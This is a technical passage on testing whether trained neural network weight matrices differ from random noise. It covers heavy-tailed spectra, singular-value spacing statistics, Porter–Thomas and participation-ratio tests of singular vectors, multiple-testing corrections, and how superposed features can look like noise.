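The rank correlation between the score and accuracy was −0.71 for a collection of ImageNet classifiers, −0.66 for Pythia and −0.77 for Qwen3.5. The two language-model results come from only six models each, so chance alone would give correlations at least as strong, in either direction, about 18% and 10% of the time, respectively. The models also differ in size, which itself affects accuracy, and the derivation requires a perfect fit to the training data, which large language models don't achieve. The correlation disappeared for vision transformers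 and for networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer. The power-law exponent $\alpha$ did worse than the score, and Wilson and colleagues found it a poor predictor of accuracy in both older and newer sets of image models.

The paper fits the High-Temperature law mostly to final layers, namely the classification layer of ResNet50 and the output matrices of Pythia models. For image networks trained on ten classes, it uses a convolutional layer because the final layer is too small. For some matrices, it leaves out the five largest and five smallest eigenvalues to make fitting easier. This is reasonable for describing the bulk, but the largest eigenvalues would reveal any separate spikes, and the paper notes that the law doesn't cover a bulk with spikes.

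Wilson and colleagues also followed networks through training. For image classifiers, the free energy tracked test error with correlations above 0.9, and test error was lowest when the ratio $\kappa/\beta$ reached its predicted optimum. Part of this agreement arises because they set $r$ to $1/\overline{x}$ at the epoch with the lowest test error. In the fitted law, $\kappa/\beta$ is essentially a measure of $\overline{x}$, so the predicted optimum is the value of $\kappa/\beta$ at that epoch. When they recomputed $r$ at each epoch without using test data, the correlation for image models was very poor.

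The Pythia results don't depend on this choice. There $\kappa$ rose during training as test loss fell. Apart from a shift for the smallest eigenvalue, the law gives squared singular values a variance of $q(1 + 2/\kappa)$ relative to their squared mean, so a higher $\kappa$ means a narrower spectrum. The output matrices of the Pythia models were moving towards the Marchenko–Pastur shape. (The paper calls a larger $\kappa$ heavier because it holds $\beta$ fixed, while Hodgkinson and colleagues rescale the law and call a smaller $\kappa$ heavier.)

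The results were mixed in deeper layers. The correlation was above 0.9 in every layer of one ResNet50 and in many of Pythia's dense matrices. But in most layers of Pythia-12B, the correlation for the combined query-key matrices was strong in the wrong direction.

A long-tailed spectrum can come from memorization alone, so the tail does not by itself show that a network has learned a rule. Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on images with randomly permuted labels, which left no rule to find, and the High-Temperature law still fitted the trained layer's spectrum very well.

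### A tail derived from the task

A theory of a single attention head goes further than curve fitting, because it calculates the spectrum from what the head has to learn. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, study a head with one matrix $W$ serving as both query and key matrix. It learns from random Gaussian tokens to imitate a target attention pattern given by a symmetric matrix $S_0$, with weight decay. For large matrices, the eigenvalues of $WW^T$, suitably scaled, match those of

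$$\eta\,\big[\,S_0 + \delta Z - \epsilon I\,\big]_+$$

Here $Z$ is a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix, and the bracket with a plus sign sets negative eigenvalues to zero. Training amounts to adding noise to the target, subtracting $\epsilon$ from every eigenvalue, setting any negative ones to zero, and rescaling the rest. The noise level $\delta$ reflects the limited number of examples. Weight decay sets $\epsilon$, because penalizing the squared entries of $W$ is the same as penalizing the sum of the eigenvalues of $WW^T$.

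Suppose $\delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$. The noise eigenvalues run from −2 to 2 before the subtraction. Afterward, about 7% of them survive in a small bulk between 0 and 0.5, and the rest are exactly zero. An isolated target eigenvalue of 4 is first inflated to 4.25 and then reduced to 2.75, well above the bulk. A target eigenvalue of 0.8 cannot be distinguished from the noise. If $\epsilon$ were above 2, all the noise would vanish and every remaining direction would be learned. The bulk does not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law in any of these cases, so fitting that law would give a meaningless edge even though noise and signal are distinct.

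As the number of examples grows, the learned spectrum is first collapsed, then has a bulk with values extending beyond it, and finally has clear outliers. The predictions matched simulations with 200-dimensional tokens.

A long tail appears when the target has one. If the target's eigenvalues fall as $i^{-b}$ with rank $i$, the head recovers the strongest first and adds weaker ones as it sees more examples. Far enough out, the recovered eigenvalues follow the same power law, with $\alpha = 1 + 1/b$. For $b = 0.75$, the value used in the simulations, $\alpha$ is about 2.3. In this model, the heavy tail is a collection of spikes of graded size, each corresponding to one eigenvalue of the target, and the task determines the tail's exponent. The remaining noise stays in a bulk below the spikes and contributes only to overfitting.

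The model is highly simplified, and Boncoraglio and colleagues get the power-law results by extending their formulas beyond the regime they derived them for. But the model shows that a spectrum can have a power-law tail and still contain separable noise.

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter language models with the OLMo 2 architecture on different amounts of text. After 20 billion tokens, a power-law tail was forming in the spectra of the attention heads. From 100 billion tokens on, the spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks, a shape that fits neither a power law nor the Marchenko–Pastur law. The feed-forward matrices kept a power-law tail, but the power law fit it less well with further training, even as the models improved. Ranking attention heads by power-law exponent was about as useful as ranking them at random for predicting which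 changes from later training on mathematics mattered.

### Telling graded spikes from a heavy-tailed law

If the tail consists of spikes of varying size added to noise, the edge is still meaningful, but the number of outliers depends heavily on where the edge is placed. If the number of singular values above $s$ falls as $s^{-3}$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 2.5$, raising the edge by 5% removes 14% of the outliers, whereas it removes none in a matrix with a clear gap. A researcher should report the count for a range of noise scales and estimate the scale from a part of the spectrum that the signal doesn't reach, or from saved initial weights. The count is also only a lower bound on the number of spikes, since spikes below the BBP transition produce no outliers.

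If the matrix follows a heavy-tailed law with no noise underneath, there is no noise edge above which to count learned directions. The fitted parameters describe the whole spectrum, so they don't show which directions were learned. The researcher can still order directions by singular value and remove them in blocks to see where performance drops, but the Marchenko–Pastur law gives no basis for calling any block noise. For heads with peaks like those in OLMo 2, the singular vectors around each peak are worth examining, because Borodin and colleagues found that the vectors that changed most in later training were concentrated there.

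Graded spikes and a heavy-tailed law can produce the same histogram, but training the network again from a different random start can help tell them apart. If the task sets the strengths of the spikes, the largest singular values should come out nearly the same each time. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, noise moves an outlier near 6 by only about 0.3%. The largest singular value of a random matrix with independent heavy-tailed entries varies much more. At $\alpha = 2.5$, the middle half of its distribution spans a factor of 1.7. The cutoff in the High-Temperature law reduces this scatter, typically to several percent, which is still far more than 0.3%.

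The comparison resembles the test in finance that checked whether the same business sectors stood out in successive periods. It has to allow for some real variation, since two runs may learn the same feature with different strengths. The comparison can also include singular vectors, but only on a side of the matrix where both networks use the same coordinates, such as the input pixels of an image classifier, because the hidden units of two networks have no common order.

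When retraining takes too much compute, a weaker check is to remove the largest singular values a few at a time and refit the noise scale to the rest. If the tail consists of graded spikes on ordinary noise, the estimate should level off once the spikes are gone, and the remaining values should pass a test against simulated Marchenko–Pastur spectra with their top values removed in the same way. Under a heavy-tailed law, the estimate should keep falling. The check loses statistical power when learned directions make up a large share of the matrix, because they then change the shape of the bulk too.

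## Testing singular vectors and the spacing of singular values

A histogram of singular values shows how many fall in each range, but not how they are spaced within it, and it omits the singular vectors. Tests of spacings and vectors need neither an edge nor an estimate of the noise scale, so researchers can apply them even to matrices with long tails.

### Level repulsion

Two singular values of a random matrix rarely lie very close together. The symmetric matrix

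$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & d \end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues separated by $\sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4b^2}$. This gap closes only if $a = d$ and $b = 0$ at the same time, which is a much rarer event than either coincidence alone. The probability of a gap smaller than $s$ therefore shrinks as $s^2$, and the density of gaps falls to zero in proportion to $s$. The squared singular values of $W$ are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix $W^TW$, so they repel one another in the same way.

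Gaps are naturally smaller where singular values are dense, so they need a common scale before anyone can compare them. Unfolding provides one by replacing each singular value with the number of singular values expected below it, according to a smoothed version of the spectrum. The average gap is then 1 everywhere. For random matrices, the gaps closely follow the Wigner surmise,

$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\, e^{-\pi s^2/4}$$

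which is exact for two-by-two Gaussian symmetric matrices and a good approximation for large ones. Unrelated values, known as Poisson levels, have gaps with density $e^{-s}$. Under the surmise, only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for unrelated values.

The Brody distribution interpolates between these cases. Its density is proportional to $s^\beta e^{-Bs^{1+\beta}}$, where $B$ keeps the average gap at 1. The Brody parameter $\beta$ is 0 for unrelated values and 1 for the surmise, so a fitted $\beta$ measures the strength of the repulsion.

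Number variance extends the comparison to longer distances. It measures how much the count of unfolded singular values varies between intervals of the same length $l$. For unrelated values the variance is $l$, whereas for random matrices it is about

$$\frac{2}{\pi^2}\Big[\ln(2\pi l) + \gamma + 1 - \frac{\pi^2}{8}\Big]$$

with $\gamma \approx 0.577$. In intervals that contain 10 singular values on average, the variance is 0.9 for a random matrix and 10 for unrelated values.

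Number variance depends on how well the spectrum is unfolded. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) warns that a smoothing curve with too many free parameters follows the fluctuations, which distorts long-range statistics. Thamm and colleagues smooth over 15 singular values on each side and don't report the number variance for intervals much longer than that.

The ratio of neighbouring gaps avoids unfolding altogether. For each pair of adjacent gaps, divide the smaller by the larger:

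$$r_i = \frac{\min(s_i, s_{i+1})}{\max(s_i, s_{i+1})}$$

Singular values at 1.000, 1.004 and 1.010 have gaps of 0.004 and 0.006, so the ratio of the smaller gap to the larger is 0.67. The local density of singular values affects both gaps equally, so it cancels out of the ratio. *The distribution of the ratio of consecutive level spacings* (Atas, Bogomolny and colleagues, 2012) gives a calculated average ratio of 0.386 for unrelated values and 0.536 for random matrices. The 0.536 figure comes from three-by-three matrices, and the paper's simulations of large matrices gave 0.5307.

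A single 512 by 512 matrix has 510 ratios, and their average has a standard error of roughly 0.01, easily small enough to distinguish 0.53 from 0.39. The difference between 0.536 and 0.5307 matters only for pooled data. With 100 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the standard error is about 0.0004, so a researcher who used 0.536 as the reference would confidently reject the noise hypothesis even if the matrices were pure noise.

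Gaps between singular values from several attention heads should be computed within each head before they are pooled, because singular values from different matrices don't repel one another. Merging the singular values first would make the spacings look like those of unrelated values even if every head were random.

### Spacings in trained networks

Thamm and colleagues tested the singular value spacings in 22 trained layers against the Wigner surmise. The layers came from four fully connected networks, a small convolutional network, and the published image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. No layer deviated significantly from it at the 5% level. The p-values ranged from 0.16, for the third dense layer of AlexNet, to 0.99. Fitted Brody parameters were between 0.79 and 1.04, mostly with errors of around 0.1. The number variance grew logarithmically, as it does for random matrices, and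 changed little during training.

The p-values are probably somewhat too high. If they were valid and every layer were pure noise, 22 independent tests would have only about a 2% chance of producing no p-value below 0.16. Neighbouring gaps are not independent and the unfolding uses the same data, so simulated Gaussian matrices would again give a more reliable reference. Still, the Brody fits are far enough from zero to rule out uncorrelated singular values.

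The test can also detect a structured matrix. As a control, Thamm and colleagues built a four-dimensional tensor out of 100 diagonal matrices with independent Gaussian entries, and reshaped it as they had reshaped the convolutional layers. The singular values of a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of its diagonal entries, so in these matrices they were independent and did not repel each other. The spacings followed the Poisson prediction before and after reshaping.

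Aarts and colleagues studied a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. Histograms of the singular value spacings for the first layer's key matrix stayed close to the surmise at the start of training, after 1,000 steps and after 5,000 steps. By then, however, the density had changed so much that a fifth of the spectrum no longer followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. The comparison with the surmise was only visual, and each of these matrices has just 16 singular values.

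Aarts and colleagues explain the persistence of repulsion by the randomness of training. The examples used at each step are a random sample, so each update has an average part and a random part. The resulting change in a squared singular value $x_i$ is

$$x_i' = x_i + K_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{g_i^2}{x_i - x_j} + \sqrt{2}\,g_i\,\eta_i$$

where $K_i$ is the drift due to the loss, $g_i$ is the strength of the noise, and $\eta_i$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The sum in the middle pushes two values apart when they come close. It arises from the same random updates as the last term, so ordinary training creates repulsion even if nothing remains of the initial weights.

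*Stochastic gradient descent and Random Matrix Theory* (Aarts, 2025) describes a test of this in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple generative model with one weight matrix, set up so that the correct final spectrum is known. The target had ten eigenvalues, including four pairs of equal ones. Training moved the learned eigenvalues towards the target but kept each pair apart. Over many runs, the gaps within pairs followed the surmise, so the spacings looked random even though the eigenvalues' positions were learned. The average gap grew as the square root of the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

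### Why random spacings say little about content

Spacings match the random prediction in far more matrices than those with independent entries of equal variance. *GOE Statistics for Levy Matrices* (2018) lists proofs for matrices with correlated entries, random graphs and some matrices whose nonzero entries lie in a band around the diagonal. The entries can also have heavy tails, provided they have a finite moment of order slightly above 2. A spacing test is therefore insensitive to unequal row scales and to a poor estimate of $\sigma$, but it is just as insensitive to most learned structure.

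Very little noise can produce random spacings. In *Fixed energy universality of Dyson Brownian motion*, Landon, Sosoe and Yau (2016) gradually add Gaussian noise to a fixed symmetric matrix that need not contain any randomness. If the matrix's eigenvalues are spread evenly enough, their local statistics match those of a random matrix once the variance of the noise, relative to the matrix, exceeds roughly $1/N$, where $N$ is the dimension. For $N = 4{,}096$, noise with ten times that variance would account for only about 0.24% of the sum of squared entries. The theorem concerns the limit of large matrices, so this figure only indicates scale, but it suggests that a weight matrix could pass a test for random spacings even if learned structure made up more than 99% of its sum of squared entries.

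Real data can also have the eigenvalue spacings of a random matrix. In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) computed the correlations between pixels across 50,000 images from standard collections of photographs and clothing pictures. The overall distribution of eigenvalues was far from the Marchenko–Pastur law and reflected real correlations in the images, but the spacings and gap ratios in the bulk agreed with those of random matrices. Levi and Oz leave open whether this random fine structure comes from the correlations themselves or from sampling noise.

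The spacings would look the same if the bulk contained many learned directions plus a little noise, so Thamm and colleagues go too far when they conclude from them that most of the weights remain random after training. A failed test is more informative, because it would suggest that the matrix splits into unrelated parts or that its eigenvalues repel only weakly, as in the High-Temperature law from the previous section.

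### The Porter–Thomas test

The singular vectors of Gaussian noise point in uniformly random directions. Each component of a vector with $m$ entries is therefore almost an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$. The Porter–Thomas test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a vector's components and that of this Gaussian.

The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula doesn't give correct p-values here, because singular vectors have length exactly one. Independent draws would give a length that varies slightly, so real singular vectors fit the Gaussian curve more closely than the formula assumes. Staats and colleagues correct for this in their 2022 paper by simulation:

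1. Draw 50,000 random Gaussian vectors with the right number of components, and scale each to length one.
2. Record the largest gap between each vector's cumulative distribution and the Gaussian curve.
3. Compute the same gap for the trained singular vector. The p-value is the fraction of simulated gaps that are at least as large.

Only the number of components matters, so one set of simulated vectors serves for every matrix with that dimension.

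Even for noise, individual p-values range from 0 to 1, so Staats and colleagues average them over 15 neighbouring singular vectors. This reveals departures from noise that span broad regions of the spectrum but hides isolated ones. If one vector has a p-value of zero and the other 14 are random, the expected average is 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected for noise.

The inverse participation ratio is a different measure of the same components:

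$$\text{IPR}(v) = \sum_{i=1}^m v_i^4$$

The inverse participation ratio of a singular vector with $m$ components equals $1/m$ if all components have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. For a random vector it is about $3/m$. It is much more sensitive to a few large components than the Porter–Thomas test. If one component of a random vector with 4,096 components is made ten times the typical size, the ratio rises by about 73%, far more than its random scatter of around 2.6%. The cumulative distribution of the components barely changes, so the Porter–Thomas test misses the difference.

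### Where trained vectors depart from noise

In the image classifiers that Thamm and colleagues tested, the singular vectors that failed the Porter–Thomas test generally belonged to the largest singular values. This held for their own fully connected networks and for the first dense layers of AlexNet and VGG19, and the inverse participation ratio showed the same pattern. A convolutional layer showed departures at both ends of the spectrum, but this result is less reliable because the layer had only 300 singular values.

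Staats and colleagues used singular vectors to locate the boundary between noise and learned structure. In the first hidden layer of a classifier trained on correct labels, the averaged p-values fell below the range they expected for noise once the raw singular values exceeded 2.3, a region containing 14.3% of the spectrum. A Marchenko–Pastur fit to the same layer put the edge near 2, in rough agreement.

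The vector test should place the boundary a little higher, because the vector of an outlier just beyond the edge is mostly noise. The excess in the inverse participation ratio scales with the square of the squared overlap. For a spike of strength 1.2 in a square matrix, the squared overlap is 0.31, so only about a tenth of the excess remains in the observed vector.

The exact figure of 14.3% also depends on a questionable error estimate. Staats and colleagues set the limit at 0.4, two standard deviations below 0.5, because they give the standard deviation of the averaged p-values as 0.05. But the average of 15 independent p-values should have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12 \times 15} \approx 0.075$, so about 9% of noise averages would fall below 0.4, rather than the intended 2%. A stricter limit would move the boundary up somewhat and flag fewer vectors.

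In the rest of the spectrum, the averaged p-values were often well above 0.5. The vectors of the largest singular values had components with a clearly nonzero mean. All the other vectors must be perpendicular to these, which keeps their means close to zero and improves the fit, so their high p-values don't show that they are more random than noise. Staats and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding ten directions with a nonzero mean to a noise matrix, which raised the average p-value to 0.71. A bulk vector with a p-value around 0.5 may therefore be slightly unusual. A better reference for the bulk is a set of random vectors perpendicular to the outliers' vectors.

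In transformers, singular vectors can depart from the random baseline at the bottom of the spectrum as well as the top. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) applied the corrected test to BERT and Llama-3.1-8B in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory*. In BERT's up projections, the vectors with the smallest singular values departed most clearly. In one of Llama's attention-output matrices, vectors departed at both ends, although such matrices had few outliers in their spectra, so testing the vectors can reveal structure that the histogram doesn't show.

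### What the vector tests miss

The Porter–Thomas test detects a learned direction only if its components look non-Gaussian in the coordinates used. If a direction combines small, unrelated contributions from many neurons, its components can look like Gaussian draws. This happened with the memorized labels described at the start, which the networks stored in directions that the test did not distinguish from random ones.

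The choice of coordinates is sometimes arbitrary. In a model such as Llama, one can merge the scale factors of the normalization layers into the neighbouring matrices, then randomly rotate the residual stream and compensate in every matrix that reads from or writes to it. The rotation leaves the model's outputs and the singular values of the merged matrices unchanged, but it makes every singular vector on the residual-stream side look Gaussian. The test is easier to interpret on the side of the feed-forward neurons, where such a rotation would change the outputs because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

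Noise alone can also produce a low p-value. If its columns have unequal scales, or if a few entries are enormous, some components of the singular vectors will be systematically larger than others. Before treating a low p-value as evidence of a learned feature, a researcher should subtract the mean and equalize the row and column scales, as described in the section on null models.

A layer can also be too close to its initial weights for the tests to detect the difference. Thamm and colleagues trained their 512-unit network in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change, by multiplying the final layer's outputs by 5 and reducing the loss to match. The network reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. The spectrum, spacings and vectors of its second hidden layer all looked random. Yet restoring that layer's initial weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer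 had learned something useful.

Subtracting the initial weights from the trained weights revealed learned structure in the singular vectors for the largest singular values, which clearly departed from noise. The difference matrix's other singular vectors were mostly random, as were the spacings between its singular values. This network was trained without weight decay, so the plain difference was the right matrix to test.

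### The random teacher

Subtraction can't help in Thamm and colleagues' example of a student network that imitates a random teacher. If the student ends up with exactly the teacher's weights, its weight matrices are draws from the null model. Any test that uses only the matrix and flags 5% of noise matrices will therefore flag the student 5% of the time, whatever statistic it uses.

The difference between the student's final and initial weights also looks random. If both matrices have independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, so does their difference, which means that its spectrum has no outliers and its singular vectors pass the Porter–Thomas test. Comparing the final weights directly with the initial ones would show that the two are unrelated, and therefore that training changed the weights. An ablation would show that the student depends on the final weights, because removing any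 direction from them makes it a worse copy of the teacher.

This task is artificial, and Thamm and colleagues argue that image classification is different because its rule fits into a few strong directions, though they leave open how far this holds for other tasks. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence of randomness unless there is a separate reason to expect that what the layer learned has low rank or favours particular neurons.

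### Choosing a test and correcting for thousands of vectors

| Question | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do neighbouring singular values repel? | Average ratio of neighbouring gaps | Almost any large matrix with a little noise passes |
| Does the repulsion extend over longer distances? | Number variance | Depends on the unfolding |
| Are a vector's components distributed like noise? | Porter–Thomas test with simulated unit vectors | Misses spread-out directions and a few large components |
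| Does a vector rely on a few neurons? | Inverse participation ratio | A few extreme weights can trigger it |
| Did a layer learn something too faint to see in the final weights? | Vector tests on the final minus initial weights | Needs the initial weights |

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular vectors on each side, so testing one side at the 5% level would flag about 205 vectors in pure noise. Averaging over separate windows of 15 vectors still leaves false positives, because around six of the roughly 273 windows in the spectrum should fall more than two standard deviations below the mean by chance.

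The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The threshold becomes $0.05/4{,}096 \approx 0.000012$, and the chance of even one false alarm in the matrix is at most 5%. But with 50,000 simulated vectors, no vector could pass this threshold if the observed vector is counted along with the simulated ones, because the smallest possible p-value is $1/50{,}001 \approx 0.00002$. The correction needs at least 82,000 simulated vectors, and preferably several times as many.

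When many vectors may depart from noise, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually more useful. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged vectors:

1. Sort the 4,096 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/4{,}096$.
3. Flag the first $k$ vectors.

If this procedure flags 400 vectors, the threshold is about 0.005, which is about 400 times less strict than Bonferroni's. On average, no more than about 20 of the 400 should be false alarms. This guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but singular vectors satisfy that only approximately because they must be perpendicular. Running the procedure on a few hundred Gaussian matrices of the same shape shows whether this matters. If it doesn't, about 5% of the matrices should have at least one flagged vector.

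The correction for multiple testing has to count every test the researcher ran, even if they report only the most striking vector. If they tested the left and right singular vectors of every matrix in a model with two statistics, the correction has to include all of those tests.

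## When learned features look like noise

In the random-teacher example, learned weights passed every test for noise, but the task was artificial. Superposition is a more ordinary reason to expect the same result. If a network stores many features as overlapping directions, each direction may be too weak to stand out, and their sum may look random. Many methods exclude this possibility by assuming the signal has low rank. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) makes this assumption but describes it as a modeling device, not a claim about trained networks.

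### Features placed at random

Suppose a network represents 4,096 features as unit vectors in a 512-dimensional space, and these vectors are the columns of a 512 by 4,096 matrix. If every feature points in an independent random direction, the entries have mean zero and variance 1/512. The Marchenko–Pastur law then applies with $q = 1/8$ and a noise scale of $\sqrt{4096/512} = 2.83$. The singular values range from 1.83 to 3.83, so their squares range from 3.3 to 14.7.

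In the large-matrix limit, the feature matrix has the same spectral bulk as Gaussian noise of the same shape and variance. It has no outliers, and its singular vectors pass the Porter–Thomas test because they are random too. Yet the network uses every column as a feature. This result follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, not from an experiment.

The squared singular values average 8, the number of features per dimension. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses the same average for random features. The spread around 8 comes from chance overlaps between the columns, as in any noise matrix. Each feature's squared overlaps with the others sum to about 8.

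### Features spread evenly

Training might arrange the features more evenly than chance would. If the 4,096 features form a tight frame, a set of vectors that covers every direction of the space equally, then all the squared singular values equal 8. The bulk collapses to a single value, which noise of this shape never produces. Comparing the whole spectrum with simulated noise would easily reveal this, but a researcher who only counted outliers would find none and might call the matrix random.

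The spectrum changes far more than the interference between features does. In a tight frame, each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 7 instead of 8.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, show when such arrangements must appear in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

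The sum of the $D_i$ can't exceed the number of dimensions. If it reaches that limit, the features split into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame. One of the paper's examples has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The squared singular values are 1.5, 1.5 and 2. A large matrix of this kind would have a few values repeated many times, unlike the continuous spread of values in a Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

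Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the sum of the $D_i$ came close to its limit. This near-saturation is good evidence against random placement in the widest models but weak evidence in the narrowest, because random unit vectors would already reach 98.6% of the limit in 16 dimensions but only 67% in 512. Rarely active features, which are the ones that make superposition worthwhile, were also less confined to a single group. They checked saturation only in toy models, whose hidden matrix, unlike a real weight matrix, has one column for each feature.

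Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a similar autoencoder with 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions. The vectors of the more important features were spread more evenly than random vectors, meaning their squared overlaps varied less. The average squared overlap was about $1/m$ in $m$ dimensions. They also measured overlaps between the rows of the output matrix, which has one row per token, in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia language models, and the average squared overlap was again roughly $1/m$.

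The average squared overlap between rows contains some information about the spectrum, because for rows of length one, the sum of all squared overlaps equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. But we can't use it to identify which kind of arrangement we have. With 50,000 tokens in $m = 4{,}096$ dimensions, the average is 0.000244 for random directions and 0.000224 for a tight frame. This 8% difference is easy to miss when the claim is only that the average is roughly $1/m$. The average also doesn't rule out large outliers. If every row had just 1.6% of its squared length along one common direction, the average would double, and the largest squared singular value would be more than 60 times the mean.

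### Many weak associations

Most weight matrices don't have one column per feature. They map one set of directions to another. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) treats such a matrix as an associative memory, a weighted sum of pairs that each link an input vector to an output vector. In the simplest case, a $d$ by $d$ matrix stores $K$ pairs of random unit vectors with equal weight:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k v_k^T$$

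$W$ consists entirely of associations the network has learned, with no noise term. Its entries have variance $K/d^2$, so the noise scale is $\sqrt{K/d}$, and each pair has strength $\sqrt{d/K}$ relative to that scale. When there are more pairs than dimensions ($K > d$), this strength is below the BBP threshold of 1, so no single pair produces a singular value that stands out from the bulk formed by the others.

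To see how close the whole spectrum comes to noise, compare the second moment of the squared singular values, which is the average of their squares. In units of the noise scale, it is 2 for a square noise matrix. For $W$, we need the sum of the following product over all choices of four pairs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$:

$$(v_a\cdot v_b)(u_b\cdot u_c)(v_c\cdot v_e)(u_e\cdot u_a)$$

Most of these terms average to zero. The exceptions are:

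- When all four indices are the same, the product is 1. There are $K$ such terms.
- When $a=b$ and $c=e$, the product is $(u_a\cdot u_c)^2$, which averages $1/d$. There are about $K^2$ such terms.
- When $b=c$ and $e=a$, the product is $(v_a\cdot v_b)^2$, which contributes the same amount again.

The total is $K + 2K^2/d$. Dividing by $d(K/d)^2 = K^2/d$, which averages over the $d$ singular values and converts to units of the noise scale, gives

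$$2 + \frac{d}{K}$$

As $K$ grows, this tends to the noise value of 2. The higher moments also converge to their noise values, so the whole spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law.

For $d = 4{,}096$ and $K = 100{,}000$, the second moment is 2.041. Free probability gives an upper edge of 2.039 instead of 2, so about ten of the 4,096 singular values would exceed the 95% threshold of 2.002. A careful test could in principle tell this matrix from noise, but overestimating the noise scale by 2% would hide the difference. The outliers also wouldn't identify any of the associations, because each pair has a strength of only 0.2 and every singular vector mixes many pairs.

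All 100,000 associations can still be recalled from the matrix, even though its spectrum is almost indistinguishable from noise. For the input $v_k$, each possible output $u_j$ gets the score $u_j^T W v_k$. The correct output scores 1 on average, while the wrong ones scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}/d = 0.077$. The correct score is therefore typically 13 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of the 99,999 wrong scores is usually only 4 to 5 standard deviations above it.

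Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, worked out the limits of this kind of storage. The plain sum of pairs recalls everything up to about $K \ln K/d^2 = 1/8$, and the example above is at 0.069. The best possible matrix reaches 1/2, which for $d = 4{,}096$ would be about 630,000 pairs. They predict that the singular values of a matrix filled to this limit follow the quarter-circle law, the Marchenko–Pastur law for a square matrix, so its spectrum would match that of pure noise.

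The predicted spectrum comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not rigorous. The prediction closely matched the spectra of trained matrices. In those experiments, Giorlandino and colleagues trained $W$ as a product of two matrices, which starts with a wider spectrum than a single noise matrix, so training moved the spectrum towards the law for pure noise. A researcher who measured learning by distance from that law would have concluded that the matrix was losing structure.

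A memory of limited rank would be easier to recognize. Giorlandino and colleagues predict that its nonzero singular values follow only the top part of the quarter circle. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank 128, the shape of one query–key product in LLaMA-3-8B, the largest of these would be about 1.10 times the smallest, compared with about 1.66 times if both factors were noise. Real attention heads do much more than store random pairs, so this isn't a prediction for them.

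All these results assume random input and output vectors and pairs of equal importance. Real language satisfies neither condition.

### What makes features visible again

Common facts matter more than rare ones, and a network may store them more strongly. Among 100,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, a pair has to be about five times as strong as the rest to cross the BBP threshold. Word frequencies vary by much more than a factor of five. Liu and colleagues found that token frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank. If pair strength also fell this way, the tenth strongest pair would be about 20 times the noise scale set by all the weaker ones. The spectrum would then have a long tail like those described earlier, with the rarest associations buried at the bottom.

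Related features also tend to point in similar directions. Return to the 4,096 unit vectors in 512 dimensions, and suppose that $g$ of them share a direction, so that any two have an average overlap of $\rho$. Together they act as a spike with squared strength $g\rho$ in raw units. The threshold works out at

$$g\rho > \sqrt{4096/512} \approx 2.8$$

A group of 40 features needs an average overlap of 0.07 to produce an outlier, and a group of 10 needs 0.28. A mean shared by all 4,096 features needs an average overlap of only 0.0007. If the shared mean accounts for 1% of each feature's squared length, the largest squared singular value is about 50, compared with an edge of 14.7. This outlier is another example of the centring trap and doesn't correspond to any individual feature.

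But correlated features don't always produce spikes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 vocabulary words appear in a passage. With a tight bottleneck or weight decay, words that occur together had similar directions, and the twelve months formed a circle. The overlap helped the network because seeing "December" is evidence for "Christmas".

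The best solution for a linear autoencoder is known exactly. It projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, so all its nonzero singular values equal 1. The spectrum is flat even though the features are strongly correlated. Words that share a direction get shorter vectors, which offsets the spike their alignment would otherwise create. Rescaling the columns to equal length, which the section on null models recommends for other reasons, can bring the spike back.

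The networks with a nonlinear function only partly followed this pattern. In one with 800 hidden dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but recovering another 4,073 required the nonlinear function. So the flat spectrum is exact only for the linear case. These experiments show that correlations can shape the singular vectors without changing the singular values. They don't show how often this happens in a language model's weight matrices.

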